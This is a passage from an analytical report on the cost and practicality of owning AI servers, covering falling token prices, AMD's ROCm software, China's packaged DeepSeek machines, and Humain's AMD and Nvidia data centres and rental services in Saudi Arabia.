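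### Falling prices

The example also assumes, as Spectro Cloud's calculator does, that hosted prices stay the same for three years. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year.

At 80% of capacity, which is very high, the MI355X machine serves 412 billion tokens in the first year. The hosted service would charge $714,000 for them. If the price falls 13-fold a year, the same number of tokens costs $55,000 in the second year and $4,000 in the third. Over the three years, the company avoids $773,000 in charges, which is less than the $928,500 it paid for the machine. At 40% use, it avoids only about $386,000.

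The rate at which prices fall is uncertain. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates from about threefold a year on one mathematics test to 1,000-fold for some levels of performance. At the lowest estimate, 3.23-fold, the machine in the example would avoid about $1 million in charges at 80% use and come out slightly ahead, but a faster decline could change that result. At 40% use, it would lose money even at the lowest rate.

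However, lower AI prices do not always mean smaller bills. Epoch AI's figure is for a fixed level of performance, but companies tend to move to stronger models and give them more work. Spectro Cloud says customers' bills keep rising even as token prices fall. If so, an owned machine may replace more spending each year, as long as its models are good enough and it has spare capacity.

An owner can also install newer models, and so gets some of the benefit of falling costs. In August, SemiAnalysis' *Running GLM-5.2 on MI355X* put the cost of coding-agent work at $0.040 per million tokens for a very large operator. In October, *Running GLM-5.3 on MI355X* put it at $0.023, with the same GPU and a newer model of the same size. The owner of a single machine may not get all of this saving, because some of the October tests used several servers together. An owner also doesn't benefit when better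 chips come out. SemiAnalysis puts the cost per token on the MI355X 67% below that on the MI325X at the same speed per user.

Newer models may also be too big for the machine. In February, Georgiou tested Kimi K2.5, which has one trillion parameters and fits on eight MI350P cards. By August, Moonshot had released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion and does not fit. Within a year of buying the machine, its owner might no longer be able to run the best open-weight model, though the machine would still be useful because smaller models keep improving.

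The case for owning a machine therefore depends mostly on control over data. If a company is not allowed to send its code or customer records to anyone else, the price of a hosted service is irrelevant, and it should compare the machine with other machines. But it would also have to keep the router from sending sensitive requests to closed models, which would save the cost of those requests but give up the closed models' better answers.

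A predictable bill is a weaker argument, because a company can also set a spending limit with a hosted service. The service stops responding when the company reaches that limit, while an overloaded machine makes everyone wait. Some companies would prefer to wait, especially if their staff depend on the tool all day.

### ROCm and CUDA

How soon an owner can use a newer model depends on how long it takes to get it running well on ROCm. Georgiou's tests show how much adjustment this could take in early 2026. DeepSeek V3.2 crashed unless he turned off one feature of AMD's library of fast routines, and models with its type of memory compression could not move working memory to the CPU. For Kimi K2.5, he had to turn off the whole library and use an unfinished version of the program that runs the models, and he used only four of the eight GPUs. With the right settings, the server completed all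 17,406 requests, but he checked only that it returned a valid response, not that the answers were correct.

ROCm has improved since then, but unevenly. Quilici and colleagues found in August that the MI355X could run Kimi K3 with short requests on the day the model was released. For long coding sessions, the most widely used open-source software was unusable on the MI355X for the first week. Nvidia's GPUs ran another model, Qwen3.5, more than 20 times faster than AMD's at one speed setting.

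The results for the GLM family are closer and depend on which program runs the model. With SGLang, an open-source program, Nvidia's GPUs were up to five times cheaper per token at high speeds, according to SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX*. SemiAnalysis reported in a companion article that with AMD's own program, ATOM, the MI355X gave more performance per dollar than Nvidia's much larger GB300 system over part of the range. But Quilici and colleagues say most AI labs do not want to use ATOM because it lacks many features. AMD's hardware seems competitive where its engineers have had time to tune the software, which takes longer for some models than for others.

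SemiAnalysis wrote in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) that it had once given AMD no chance of catching up with Nvidia, but had later given it a meaningful chance.

In a turnkey system, the difference between ROCm and CUDA matters mainly when the buyer wants to replace the supplied model. Improvements may also take longer to reach older GPUs. The MI325X cannot use one of the 4-bit formats that newer AMD GPUs handle directly, which is one reason Georgiou had to turn off the fast library for Kimi K2.5. Before buying any AMD system, including AI in a Box, a company should ask which new models the seller will adapt to its GPU, how soon after release, and for how many years.

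## Packaged DeepSeek machines in China, and whether first AI projects grow

Chinese organisations bought thousands of packaged AI machines in 2025, but by July the companies selling them could name almost no customer that had ordered more. The machines, called 一体机 ("all-in-one machine") in Chinese, are servers with an open-weight model already installed, at first usually R1, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in January 2025. They are a useful test of Tareq Amin's advice to start with one workload and scale from there, because so many buyers started with a single machine.

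### Sellers and prices

Dozens of companies entered the market within months. In May 2025, Liang reported over 100 DeepSeek-branded systems in *China's AI appliance chaos*. By October, CAICT, a Chinese government research institute, had counted nearly 100 sellers in its *大模型一体机应用研究报告* (2025). The sellers included the server makers H3C and IEIT Systems, as well as Huawei, Lenovo, Baidu and China Mobile.

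The most expensive machines ran the full R1 model, which has 671 billion parameters and takes up 671 GB at 8 bits per parameter. Many used the H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for China to comply with US export rules. Eight H20s with 96 GB each could hold the model with 97 GB to spare. Cheaper machines ran "distilled" versions with 70 billion parameters or fewer, which DeepSeek made by training smaller models on R1's answers.

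*The latest notes on DeepSeek’s all-in-one machine* (Zhao, 2025), published by the Chinese technology site Leiphone, has the most detailed prices. Zhao interviewed sellers and dealers, some under pseudonyms. TMTPost's *大模型一体机，开始缩水了* (October 2026) adds a price for machines with Chinese chips, and *AI一体机市场“狂飙”,国产大模型落地引领市场新潮流* (文, 2025) gives Lenovo's entry price. The dollar figures assume 7.2 yuan to the dollar.

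| Machine | Price or budget | In US dollars | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full R1 on H20 GPUs | 1.3–1.5 million yuan | $180,000–$210,000 | Zhao |
| Full R1 on Chinese chips, often two linked machines | Nearly 4 million yuan | About $550,000 | TMTPost |
| Typical customer's budget by mid-2025 | 200,000–400,000 yuan | $28,000–$56,000 | Zhao |
| Lenovo's cheapest offer, March 2025 | From 50,000 yuan | From $7,000 | 文 |

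Even the full R1 machine on H20s cost less than half as much as the $450,000 server in AMD's Instinct Coder.

No complete count of sales appears to exist. CAICT relied on a forecast by the broker Zhejiang Securities that customers would need 150,000 machines in 2025 and 720,000 in 2027. The forecast looks too high. Zhao reported that some manufacturers still sold at least 1,000 machines a month in May 2025, but even ten manufacturers selling 1,000 a month all year would sell only 120,000. The forecast also put the 2027 market above 500 billion yuan, or about 700,000 yuan per machine, roughly twice what most customers were willing to spend by mid-2025.

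The research firm IDC put Chinese sales of large-model "solutions", a related market, at 3.07 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, according to Huanqiu's *IDC:大模型市场爆发,百度智能云在AI大模型解决方案市场份额占16.6%*. Zhao's contacts put the machine business of some leading sellers at close to 10 billion yuan each over the same months. Either IDC leaves out most of the hardware or the industry's figures are inflated, so neither number reliably shows how many machines customers bought.

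### Who bought them, and why

State-owned companies and financial institutions placed many of the large early orders. Zhao reported that they often bought from approved lists of hardware suppliers, which favoured manufacturers they already knew. Many mainly wanted to report that they had deployed AI. One state-owned company in Guangdong issued a tender of nearly 30 pages for a 400,000-yuan machine, but its six-line list of what to buy did not mention the type of chip.

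Leading hardware makers sold supporting software with only 10–20% of their machines, according to Zhao. Yet 61.7% of the sellers CAICT surveyed included document search in every machine they offered (the survey's percentages all fit a sample of 47). The two figures aren't directly comparable, because CAICT gave small sellers the same weight as large ones, but together they suggest that many of the biggest buyers bought the server without the software their employees would have used.

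By mid-2025, most orders came instead from universities, local companies and the governments of smaller cities, usually for one or two cheaper machines. These buyers asked for smaller models and had particular tasks in mind, which is closer to what Amin recommends.

### How much the buyers used them

Zhao found only one leading seller with a repeat order, which a research institute had placed for two machines. A dealer who had sold 20 or 30 machines said only one was really in use. ChinAI's *Shallow, Narrow, and Slow*, a commentary by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, concludes that these machines had barely spread beyond early adopters, but it relies on Zhao's reporting and adds no new data on use.

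This evidence is limited. Most buyers had owned their machines for less than six months, which left little time to need another. Some may have expanded by renting computing instead, and dealers do not always know what customers do after delivery. But sellers usually have reason to talk up demand, and these dealers did not, which makes their accounts somewhat more credible.

The dealer's one success was a trading company with hundreds of shops. It ran its own customer-service model on an H20 machine, which let one employee manage four or five shops instead of one or two. The company expected the savings to cover the hardware and fine-tuning by the following year. A company with 300 shops would need about 67 employees for this work instead of 200, while one with ten shops would save only four or five jobs for much the same hardware and fine-tuning costs.

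Hospitals had more trouble. Zhao reported that a machine might not serve enough people at once in a large hospital, and that small hospitals' computer systems were often too outdated to connect to it. Departments also kept their data separately. One seller's representative said that models with 70 billion parameters could run a small demonstration of document search or an AI agent but had difficulty running either reliably.

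Setting up the machines also took longer than the advertising suggested. 文 repeated Lenovo's claim that a customer could deploy one in hours. Another salesman told Zhao that reliability testing at the customer's site had at first taken over a month and still took one to two weeks.

CAICT describes several successes, but the results appear to come from the sellers and their customers. The most believable comes from a power company in Fujian, where a Baidu machine helped staff diagnose overloaded equipment. It cut each diagnosis from 20 working days to 5 and should save 1,500 working days a year, or the work of about six full-time employees. A steelmaker's reported 15% cut in steelmaking costs is much harder to believe, because raw materials account for most of the cost of steel.

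### The market in 2026

Sales of high-end machines fell sharply in 2026 while smaller "AI boxes" became more popular, according to TMTPost, which gives no sales figures. Most mid-range machines now run models of at most 70 billion parameters. TMTPost explains that most customers want help with questions and documents, which smaller models do well enough, and that higher memory prices have made large machines poor value.

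Higher hardware prices helped earlier buyers. TMTPost reports that an owner can now resell a machine bought in early 2025 for at least its original price. It repeats an online commenter's story about a state-owned company that abandoned its AI project, sold its five servers to another team at a profit and paid the staff a bonus. So hardware can still have resale value after a failed trial. But anyone buying now pays the higher price and could lose money if the shortage ends.

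Newer models may also get more out of the old machines. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash has 552 billion parameters, so at 8 bits it would leave 216 GB free on eight 96 GB H20s, more than twice what R1 would leave. TMTPost calls this an upgrade that needs no new GPUs, but warns that older machines may need software changes first. It expects agents that work around the clock to reduce idle time, but has no measurements of how busy the machines are.

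### How many AI trials grow

Surveys in other countries also find that most companies put only a minority of their AI trials into regular use. Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries in August and September 2025 for its *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026). A quarter said their organisations had moved at least 40% of their AI experiments into production, and 54% expected to reach that level within six months.

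Deloitte surveyed only organisations that already used AI every day, which excluded companies that had given up on it or never started. Results would probably be worse for beginners, the intended customers of AI in a Box. The leaders surveyed also estimated their own success. A system in production may not be profitable, and while 66% reported better efficiency or productivity, only 20% reported higher revenue. Seventy of the respondents were in Saudi Arabia, too few to support firm conclusions about Saudi companies.

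*Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026), a survey by the venture capital firm Madrona, had similar results. Over 12 months, 83% of the companies put fewer than half of their trials into production, and only 1% put more than three quarters into production. *Executive Survey AI Moves from Pilots to Production*, a more optimistic survey of 197 respondents by the consulting firm Bain in late 2025, found that the share of trials going into production was rising for most kinds of use. This is compatible with the other surveys, since the share can rise and still be low. All three firms make money from companies' interest in AI, as advisers or investors.

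The best-known success rate is much lower, at 5%. It comes from a 2025 MIT study, which reported that 95% of organisations were getting no return from generative AI. *The State of AI in the Enterprise*, by Wing, another investor, points out that the MIT survey asked how many trials companies had launched and how many they had deployed at scale. That does not measure financial return, and the study also used the 5% figure for several different claims. It is therefore weak evidence that AI projects fail to pay.

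A low success rate can also result from sensible experimenting. One technology chief told Wing that 75% of trials went ahead because the company chose them carefully. Another was running 1,000 experiments and would be happy if 10% worked. If each trial costs little and a success is worth a lot, the second approach may earn more.

The first trial on a packaged machine has to justify the whole purchase, but each later one costs almost nothing until the machine is full. A buyer with ten ideas to test therefore gets much more from it than a buyer with one, and many of the early Chinese buyers seem to have had no ideas to test.

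### Which obstacles a packaged machine removes

Deloitte attributes many stalled projects to the difference between a trial and daily use. A small team can run a trial on cleaned-up data, without connecting it to other systems. Daily use requires security and legal checks, monitoring, maintenance and connections to existing software. A project planned for three months can take 18. The table lists the main obstacles and what a machine installed at the customer's site can do about them.

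| Obstacle | Evidence | What a packaged machine does |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 43% of Deloitte's respondents call their technical infrastructure highly prepared | Solves it for a trial, but may be too small for wider use |
| Privacy and security | 73% worry about them, more than about any other risk | Keeps data on site, but the company still has to control access |
| Scattered data | 40% call their data management highly prepared; Chinese hospitals had this problem | Little, because the customer has to organise the data |
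| Skills | 20% call their staff highly prepared | Saves assembling the system, but not training employees |
| Workflow | 84% have not redesigned jobs around AI | Nothing, unless the seller also helps change how people work |

In Yicai Global's *All-in-One AI Tools Take Center Stage at MWC Shanghai 2025* (2025), IDC analyst Cui Kai argued for the machines because they keep data local, shorten deployment and make it easier for smaller companies to start. The table supports this for the start of a project, but most of the obstacles to wider use are in the lower rows, where the machine helps least.

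Chinese suppliers were still describing the same problems in November 2026. An executive of the cloud company UniCloud said in CBINEWS's *AI投入不断加码，政企为何"用不起来* (2026) that GPUs bought at different times often sit underused in separate systems, and that early experiments are hard to expand. 陶 (2026), in *政企AI的“最后一公里*, notes that installing a system on site determines where it runs, but not which data an AI agent may use or who answers for its actions. Both articles promote products meant to solve these problems, but Zhao's interviews and Deloitte's survey suggest similar problems.

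CAICT advises buyers to test a machine on their own data before buying and to choose one with room for more GPUs or a second server. It considers the machines best for organisations with stable needs, money and technical staff, which does not describe a typical company just starting with AI.

### How far the comparison applies to Saudi Arabia

TMTPost reports that H20 sales in China stopped in April 2025 and that single machines with Chinese chips often did not have enough memory for the full R1. The fall in high-end sales was therefore partly due to a shortage of suitable chips. Eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs have 2,304 GB of memory, enough for three copies of R1, so a Saudi company that can get them would not face this limit.

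State purchasing makes the Saudi and Chinese markets more alike. If companies with close ties to the Saudi government buy AI in a Box to show support for national AI plans, the first orders will be as weak a sign of its usefulness as the early Chinese orders were. A second order from the same customer would be much better evidence.

AI in a Box differs most from China's packaged DeepSeek machines in the number of sellers. Competition in China was so strong that an offer of about 200,000 yuan might win a tender budgeted at 300,000 or 400,000. Only Humain and AMD have announced AI in a Box, so a buyer has less room to bargain. But Humain also sells data-centre computing, so it gains more than a server dealer does when a customer's first project grows.

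## The AMD, Cisco and Humain data centres in Saudi Arabia

A company that outgrows AI in a Box could move its work to the data centres that Humain is developing with AMD and Cisco. The three companies have one cluster (a group of servers that work together) running in Saudi Arabia. They aim to have up to 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), of AI computing there by 2030. Operators measure data centres by power because electricity and cooling limit how many GPUs a building can hold.

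### The 2025 agreements

On 13 May 2025, the day after Humain's launch, AMD and Humain announced that they would invest up to $10 billion in 500 MW of AI computing over five years. According to AMD (2025), Humain would provide the buildings, power and fibre connections, and AMD would provide the processors and software. Humain said that Cisco would design and secure the infrastructure. The companies described a network of sites from Saudi Arabia to the United States, so they may have planned to build some of the 500 MW outside the kingdom.

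They also promised "multi-exaflop" capacity by early 2026, which would take relatively few chips. An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. An MI355X can do up to about 5 million billion at 8-bit precision, so 200 of them make an exaflop. A thousand would have been enough to keep the promise and would draw about 1.4 MW, less than 0.3% of the 500 MW.

In November 2025, Cisco joined AMD and Humain as a founding investor in a joint venture that plans to deploy up to 1 GW by 2030. This target probably includes the earlier 500 MW, because AMD (2025) presented the venture as an extension of the same partnership. AMD and Cisco are the venture's exclusive technology partners, although Humain runs a separate cloud on Nvidia GPUs. AllMind's *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture*, a summary of an interview with the three chief executives, adds that AMD and Cisco hold minority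 stakes and share profits and losses. Both companies sell equipment to the venture, so they can earn money even if it makes little profit.

The venture's first phase was to be a 100 MW data centre with AMD's MI450 GPUs, and the partners expected the venture to start operating in 2026. In Reuters' *AMD, Cisco and Saudi's Humain launch AI joint venture* (2025), Amin said that Luma AI, a startup that makes video-generating models, had contracted to buy all 100 MW.

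### What is running and what is planned

On 31 August 2026, the day they launched AI in a Box, Humain and AMD announced with Cisco that a cluster of MI355X GPUs was live in Saudi Arabia and serving customers. Their press release does not give the cluster's size. Middle East AI News reported that Lisa Su called it AMD's largest inference cluster outside the United States, and that Amin said Humain would deploy 13,000 AMD GPUs in 2026. The 13,000 figure is a plan, not a count of GPUs already running, and no other source appears to confirm it.

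The partners now plan to start installing up to 250 MW of MI400-series GPUs in 2027, and AMD expects the first of this capacity to come online in the second half of that year. The first phase was meant to use the MI450, which belongs to the MI400 series, so its GPUs will apparently arrive later than planned. The partners have not said whether the MI355X cluster belongs to the joint venture or to Humain alone. If it belongs to the joint venture, they could argue that it met the 2026 start date. They also did not say in August what had happened to the 100 MW data centre or to Luma's contract.

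The partners said the venture was "on track" for 1 GW by 2030. A delay to the first phase leaves less time to reach that target but doesn't make it impossible. Even if all 250 MW is running by the end of 2027, they would have to add 750 MW in three years.

Humain has announced new financing and customers since September, but the three partners do not appear to have reported further progress on the AMD project. The table shows where each part stood in early December 2026.

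| Part of the project | Size | Status |
|---|---|---|
| MI355X cluster | Not disclosed | Running and open to customers |
| AMD GPUs for 2026 | 13,000, according to Amin | Planned for the year, with no later count |
| First phase of the joint venture | 100 MW | Contracted to Luma in 2025, with no sign that it is running |
| MI400-series phase | Up to 250 MW | Planned from 2027 |
| Whole joint venture | Up to 1 GW | Target for 2030 |

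These figures overlap and should not be added together. For instance, the 250 MW may include the original 100 MW.

### How large the cluster is

An MI355X draws up to 1,400 watts, which gives a rough idea of how much power Amin's 13,000 GPUs would need:

*13,000 GPUs × 1,400 watts = 18.2 MW*

The 13,000 GPUs would fill 1,625 eight-GPU servers. The GPUs in each server draw about 11 kilowatts (kW), and the CPUs, memory, fans and networking need power too. If these add 40%, each server draws nearly 16 kW and the whole cluster about 25 MW, not including cooling. The next table uses the same assumption to convert the partners' other figures into MI355X GPUs. Newer GPUs generally draw more power and do more work, so the actual number of GPUs will be lower.

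| System | Power for computing | MI355X GPUs | Equivalent in eight-GPU servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One server | 16 kW | 8 | 1 |
| GPUs planned for 2026 | 25 MW | 13,000 | 1,625 |
| First phase of the joint venture | 100 MW | 51,000 | 6,400 |
| Phase starting in 2027 | 250 MW | 128,000 | 16,000 |
| 2030 target | 1 GW | 510,000 | 64,000 |

Even if Humain deploys all 13,000 GPUs, it will have only about a quarter of the computing power planned for the first phase. That is still a lot for Saudi Arabia, whose data centres had a total capacity of 467 MW in early 2026, according to official figures cited in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). The 2030 target is more than twice that capacity.

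The cluster's 13,000 GPUs are more than enough for a company that starts with AI in a Box. One MI355X has enough memory for about 140 simultaneous conversations with ALLaM, so 13,000 could hold about 1.8 million. A company that outgrew an eight-GPU server and needed four times as much computing would rent 32 GPUs. The cluster could serve about 400 such companies if larger customers had not already taken the capacity.

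### Moving from a box to the cluster

Neither Humain nor AMD has described how a customer would move from AI in a Box to the cluster, but the similarities between the two systems suggest how it could work.

| | AI in a Box | Humain's cluster | What is documented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processors | Instinct GPUs and EPYC CPUs | MI355X GPUs and EPYC CPUs | Both, except which Instinct GPU is in the box |
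| GPU software | Probably ROCm | ROCm | The cluster only |
| Network between servers | Probably none, if the box is one server | Cisco switches with 800-gigabit connections | The cluster only |
| Contract | Probably a purchase | GPU rental | The cluster only |
| Location of data | Probably the customer's site | Humain's data centre | The cluster only |

The customer would copy its model, documents and application to Humain's servers, check that the copies gave the same results, and then switch its staff to them. Engineers usually package such software in containers, which hold a program and most of what it needs to run, so they would not have to rebuild it. Over a 1-gigabit-a-second connection, the 68 GB version of ALLaM would take about nine minutes to copy and a 10-terabyte document archive about 22 hours.

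The customer might hardly notice the different network. If its model fits on one server, it can serve more people by running copies on several servers and dividing the users among them, and the servers then exchange little data. The customer would need the fast connections only to train a large model or run one too big for a single server, and its engineers would then have to set up the software to split the work.

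If the box contains a different GPU, such as an older Instinct model or a card like the MI350P, the customer might have to change settings to get good performance from the MI355X, and perhaps again for the MI400 series.

The change of contract matters more for a company's budget, because the company would start paying for every hour it reserved. Humain has not said what minimum number of GPUs, rental period or price it would offer AI in a Box customers. The customers it has announced for its data centres take 50 or 100 MW each, roughly 800 to 1,600 times the power a company with four servers needs, so a small customer might not get much attention. A company that buys the box because Amin promised it could "scale from there" would be safer getting the rental terms in writing first.

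AMD promises customers "greater control over where their data resides" in its press release, but moving work from the box to the cluster would still send data to Humain. A company could keep the box for confidential documents and use the cluster for everything else. It might also rent the cluster for a few days to fine-tune a model, then run the tuned model on the box, if it could remove confidential information from the training examples.

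### How Humain pays for its data centres

Humain has relied mainly on money from the Saudi state. Kurt Davis Jr of the consulting firm Alvarez & Marsal told Hancock that PIF had been explicit about wanting its companies to need less state money. Humain has since raised money from Aramco and a state infrastructure fund, and hopes to raise more from private investors.

| Source | Amount | Purpose | Status |
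|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco | About $2.6 billion in 2026 | Humain as a whole | Part of the completed share purchase |
| Infrastructure fund, first loan | Up to $293 million | GPUs for about 25 MW | Signed |
| Infrastructure fund, second loan | Up to $373 million | Grid connections for up to 1 GW | Signed |
| Proposed data-centre fund | $2.5 billion at first | 250 MW of data centres | Seeking investors |
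| Stock-market listing | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | In preparation |

The two loans come from the National Infrastructure Fund, known as Infra. In January 2026, Infra and Humain agreed on non-binding terms for up to $1.2 billion to develop as much as 250 MW of data centre capacity (Arab News, *PIF-backed Humain secures up to $1.2bn to expand AI infrastructure*, 2026). On 8 November they signed the loans, which are worth up to $667 million (CairoScene, *Saudi Arabia's Infra & HUMAIN Sign $667 Million AI Financing Deals*, 2026). That is 56% of the money in the January terms, but the loans pay for GPUs for only a tenth of the capacity, because the larger loan is for substations and power lines. Humain has not disclosed how much it has borrowed.

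The 25 MW in the first loan matches the estimate for 13,000 MI355X GPUs. This may be a coincidence, since neither side named the maker of the GPUs and Humain is also expanding its Nvidia systems.

The original agreement with AMD, $10 billion for 500 MW, works out to $20 million per megawatt. At that rough rate, the 250 MW phase would cost about $5 billion and the full gigawatt about $20 billion. Aramco's cash and the two loans come to about $3.3 billion, enough for 163 MW. The proposed fund would raise that to 288 MW. Humain won't have to pay for the joint venture alone, because AMD and Cisco are investors too, but its money also has to cover its Nvidia systems, models and applications.

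Most of the money raised so far comes from the state. The Saudi government controls Aramco, and the country's economy minister chairs Infra, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026). These deals reduce what Humain needs from PIF, but they don't show that private investors would risk their own money on its data centres.

The proposed fund would be a better test. People familiar with the plan said Humain wants to raise the $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, according to الاقتصادية's *هيوماين" السعودية تستهدف صندوقاً بـ2.5 مليار دولار لبناء مراكز بيانات* (2026). The fund would help pay for data centres that Humain is building with the Saudi company Al Moammar Information Systems. These data centres could eventually grow to 1 GW.

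Amin also wants to list Humain's shares in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029 and is hiring experts to prepare. Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026) noted in September that Humain had not set a definite timetable or decided how much to raise. Davis thinks a listing would give Humain permanent capital and make borrowing cheaper, since lenders could see audited accounts. But he points out that Humain would still be in the middle of construction in 2029, with most of its spending ahead of it, so investors would have to value data centres that did not yet exist.

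### Whether Humain will find enough customers

Humain plans to have 3 GW of AI data-centre capacity by 2030, including its projects with other partners, according to the press release published by Abdel Azim. The deals it has announced with customers come to about 250 MW, or 8% of that. Besides Luma's 100 MW, Humain agreed to set aside at least 50 MW for the Canadian AI company Cohere, according to Zawya's *Saudi Arabia's Humain, Canada's Cohere to work together on AI compute*. In October 2026 it announced 50 MW of Nvidia computing for an unnamed US customer, according to The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026). That month it also signed a preliminary agreement with the cloud company Nebius for up to 50 MW, according to Baxtel's *Data Center News* (2026). Nebius would have to find customers for the computing it rents.

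Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026) argues that announced capacity is not the same as demand, and that the state could be left with idle power lines if customers arrive too slowly. It reports that Infra normally lends only to projects with at least half their capacity contracted or "in advanced negotiation". This safeguard is weaker than it appears because a project could qualify without any signed customers.

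Luma's contract is also weak evidence of independent demand. Humain led the $900 million funding round in which Luma agreed to become its customer, and AMD's investment arm took part, according to Latham & Watkins (2026), the law firm that advised AMD. Some of the money Luma pays for computing may therefore have come from its suppliers. For example, if each GPU and its share of the other equipment need 2 kW, and a GPU rents for $2 an hour, 100 MW would power 50,000 GPUs, which would cost $876 million a year to rent. Luma would spend nearly all of the $900 million in one year, so it would need much higher revenue or new investors to keep paying.

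Humain plans to use the same approach more widely. According to Hancock, Amin said Humain's planned $10 billion venture fund will invest only in companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the country. This could attract customers who would not have come otherwise, and some may become profitable customers, but until they do, Humain is partly paying for its own sales.

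Some evidence also suggests that demand will be real. Saudi data-centre capacity grew sevenfold from 2021 to early 2026, but Alvarez & Marsal estimates that the country still has only 12 watts of capacity per person, compared with around 50 in the United States and the United Arab Emirates. Cisco found that 91% of Saudi organisations planned to use AI agents but only 29% had robust GPU capacity. However, Cisco sells the equipment they would need, and a company can pay per token to use agents instead of owning or renting a GPU.

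Local demand is unlikely to fill Humain's data centres by 2030, even if it grows fast. If demand reached 50 watts per person, the whole country would need about 1.9 GW, well short of the 3 GW that Humain alone plans. Humain therefore needs foreign customers, and it aims to become a leading exporter of AI. Those customers may hesitate after the drone strikes on data centres elsewhere in the Gulf in March 2026. Humain also needs US export approval for its GPUs.

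Humain told Bloomberg in early September that its timeline was on track despite the war between the United States and Iran, according to Hancock. Its goal then was 1.9 GW by 2030 and over 6 GW by 2034. By November it was giving 3 GW as the goal for 2030, without explaining whether it had raised the goal or was measuring capacity differently. The live cluster and the signed loans show that Humain can complete some of what it announces, but the delay to the MI450 GPUs is a reason to doubt the schedule. An early test will come in the second half of 2027, when the partners expect their first MI400-series capacity.

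## Renting AI computing inside Saudi Arabia

A Saudi company can already rent GPUs and use AI models on computers inside the kingdom through Humain, without buying a machine or waiting for the AMD data centres to grow. Amazon also plans to open data centres in the kingdom. The table shows what Humain and Amazon offered or had promised in early December 2026. Neither appears to have published prices for AI services there.

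| Service | What the customer gets | Where it runs | Models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humain's Nvidia cloud | Rented GPUs and hosted models | Humain's Saudi data centres | Several, or the customer's own | Running |
| HUMAIN Node | Access to models | Not stated | humain-m3, with others planned | Open, with humain-m3 as a preview |
| HUMAIN ONE | Software for building and running AI agents | A Saudi cloud or Amazon's data centres | Includes xAI's Grok | Running in the kingdom |
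| Routing platform | Automatic choice of a model for each request | Not stated | Many, from several developers | Announced in July, no confirmed launch |
| Amazon's Saudi region | General cloud services, including AI models | Three groups of data centres in the kingdom | No list yet, but ALLaM "soon" | Promised for December |

### Humain's Nvidia cloud

At LEAP, Humain launched a cloud service that runs on Nvidia's B300 GPUs. Customers can use it to develop, adapt or run models. A server with eight B300s has nearly as much memory as one with eight of AMD's MI355X GPUs, so it can run much the same models. Middle East AI News reported that Saudi Arabia's Ministry of Commerce, one of the first customers, uses the service for inspections, fraud detection and business registration.

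Humain said customers were already using over 90% of the cluster, which Middle East AI News took as confirmation that demand exceeds supply. But Humain has not disclosed the cluster's size, and 90% of a small cluster would not be much demand. It is also unclear whether the GPUs are busy over 90% of the time or customers have only reserved over 90% of them.

If Humain's machines really are that busy, it can spread their costs over about four times as many working hours as an office that uses its own machine only during the day. That should let Humain charge less per token, but new customers might have to wait for space. Humain plans to expand the service to about 35 megawatts by mid-2027, enough for roughly 2,200 eight-GPU servers at the 16 kW each assumed earlier.

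Customers who want a model without managing GPUs have had another option since August 2025, when Humain put two of OpenAI's open-weight models on chips from the US company Groq in Humain's Saudi data centres. Zawya reported that the larger model, gpt-oss-120B, produced over 500 tokens a second. At that speed, an agent could write 10,000 tokens of code in 20 seconds. It would take 12 minutes at the 14 tokens a second measured for GLM on AMD's MI325X, though part of the difference is because gpt-oss-120B is much smaller than GLM.

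HUMAIN Node is Humain's newer service for accessing AI models. At launch it offered a preview of humain-m3, a 428-billion-parameter Arabic model that the Chinese company MiniMax built for Humain. According to GDN Online, humain-m3 had the highest average score of the leading models tested on seven public Arabic benchmarks. Humain announced this result itself, so a company should test the model on its own documents.

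Humain also planned to release the weights of humain-m3. At 8 bits per parameter, they would take up 428 GB and fit on two MI355X GPUs with 148 GB to spare. A company could then test the model on HUMAIN Node and later move it to its own machine, if the licence allows commercial use.

LLM Reference's *HUMAIN Node*, a directory entry from September, listed one model and no price. Foreign prices give a rough idea of what such a service might cost. Scaleway's *Model-as-a-service Pricing* lists DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at €0.60 per million tokens read and €1.80 per million written. If 500 employees each used the model to read 20,000 tokens and write 2,500 a day, 250 days a year, the company would pay about €2,060 a year. Even at ten times that price, it would pay far less than the $250,000 a year estimated earlier for a machine like Instinct Coder. Agents that work all day would use many times more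 tokens and reduce the difference.

### HUMAIN ONE

HUMAIN ONE is Humain's platform for AI agents. It connects to the software a company already uses for finance, staff records and planning. Customers can choose agents from a marketplace or build their own. Amin told The National (2025) that he also wanted customers to distribute the agents they build.

In a May press release, HUMAIN (2026) lists five components. HUMAIN Code is a workspace for building AI products, and H2O is a toolkit for creating and coordinating agents. HUMAIN Fabric stores and manages company data, HUMAIN Guardian checks quality, and HUMAIN Eye looks for security problems. For example, if a company built an agent to check suppliers' invoices, Fabric could supply the purchase orders and Guardian could test whether the agent matched them to the invoices correctly.

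The platform runs in a Saudi cloud and encrypts data with AES-256, a strong standard method. Encryption protects stored files from thieves, but a model normally has to process requests unencrypted, so customers still have to trust the operator. Humain also plans to sell HUMAIN ONE worldwide through Amazon's online software marketplace. A Saudi customer that bought it there before Amazon's Saudi data centres opened would presumably have to run it abroad, which the law may not allow for some data.

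Amin said in May that organisations were "no longer looking for experimentation", but less than four months later he recommended AI in a Box as a way to experiment. HUMAIN ONE seems better suited to a company that already knows which tasks it wants to automate. Such a company should find out whether agents built with Humain's toolkit can run elsewhere, because rewriting dozens of them could cost more than switching to another model.

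### The routing platform

In July 2026 Amin announced a platform that would automatically choose a model for each request, as Instinct Coder's router does. It would also choose the hardware, which matters to Humain because it has chips from Nvidia, AMD, Qualcomm and Groq.

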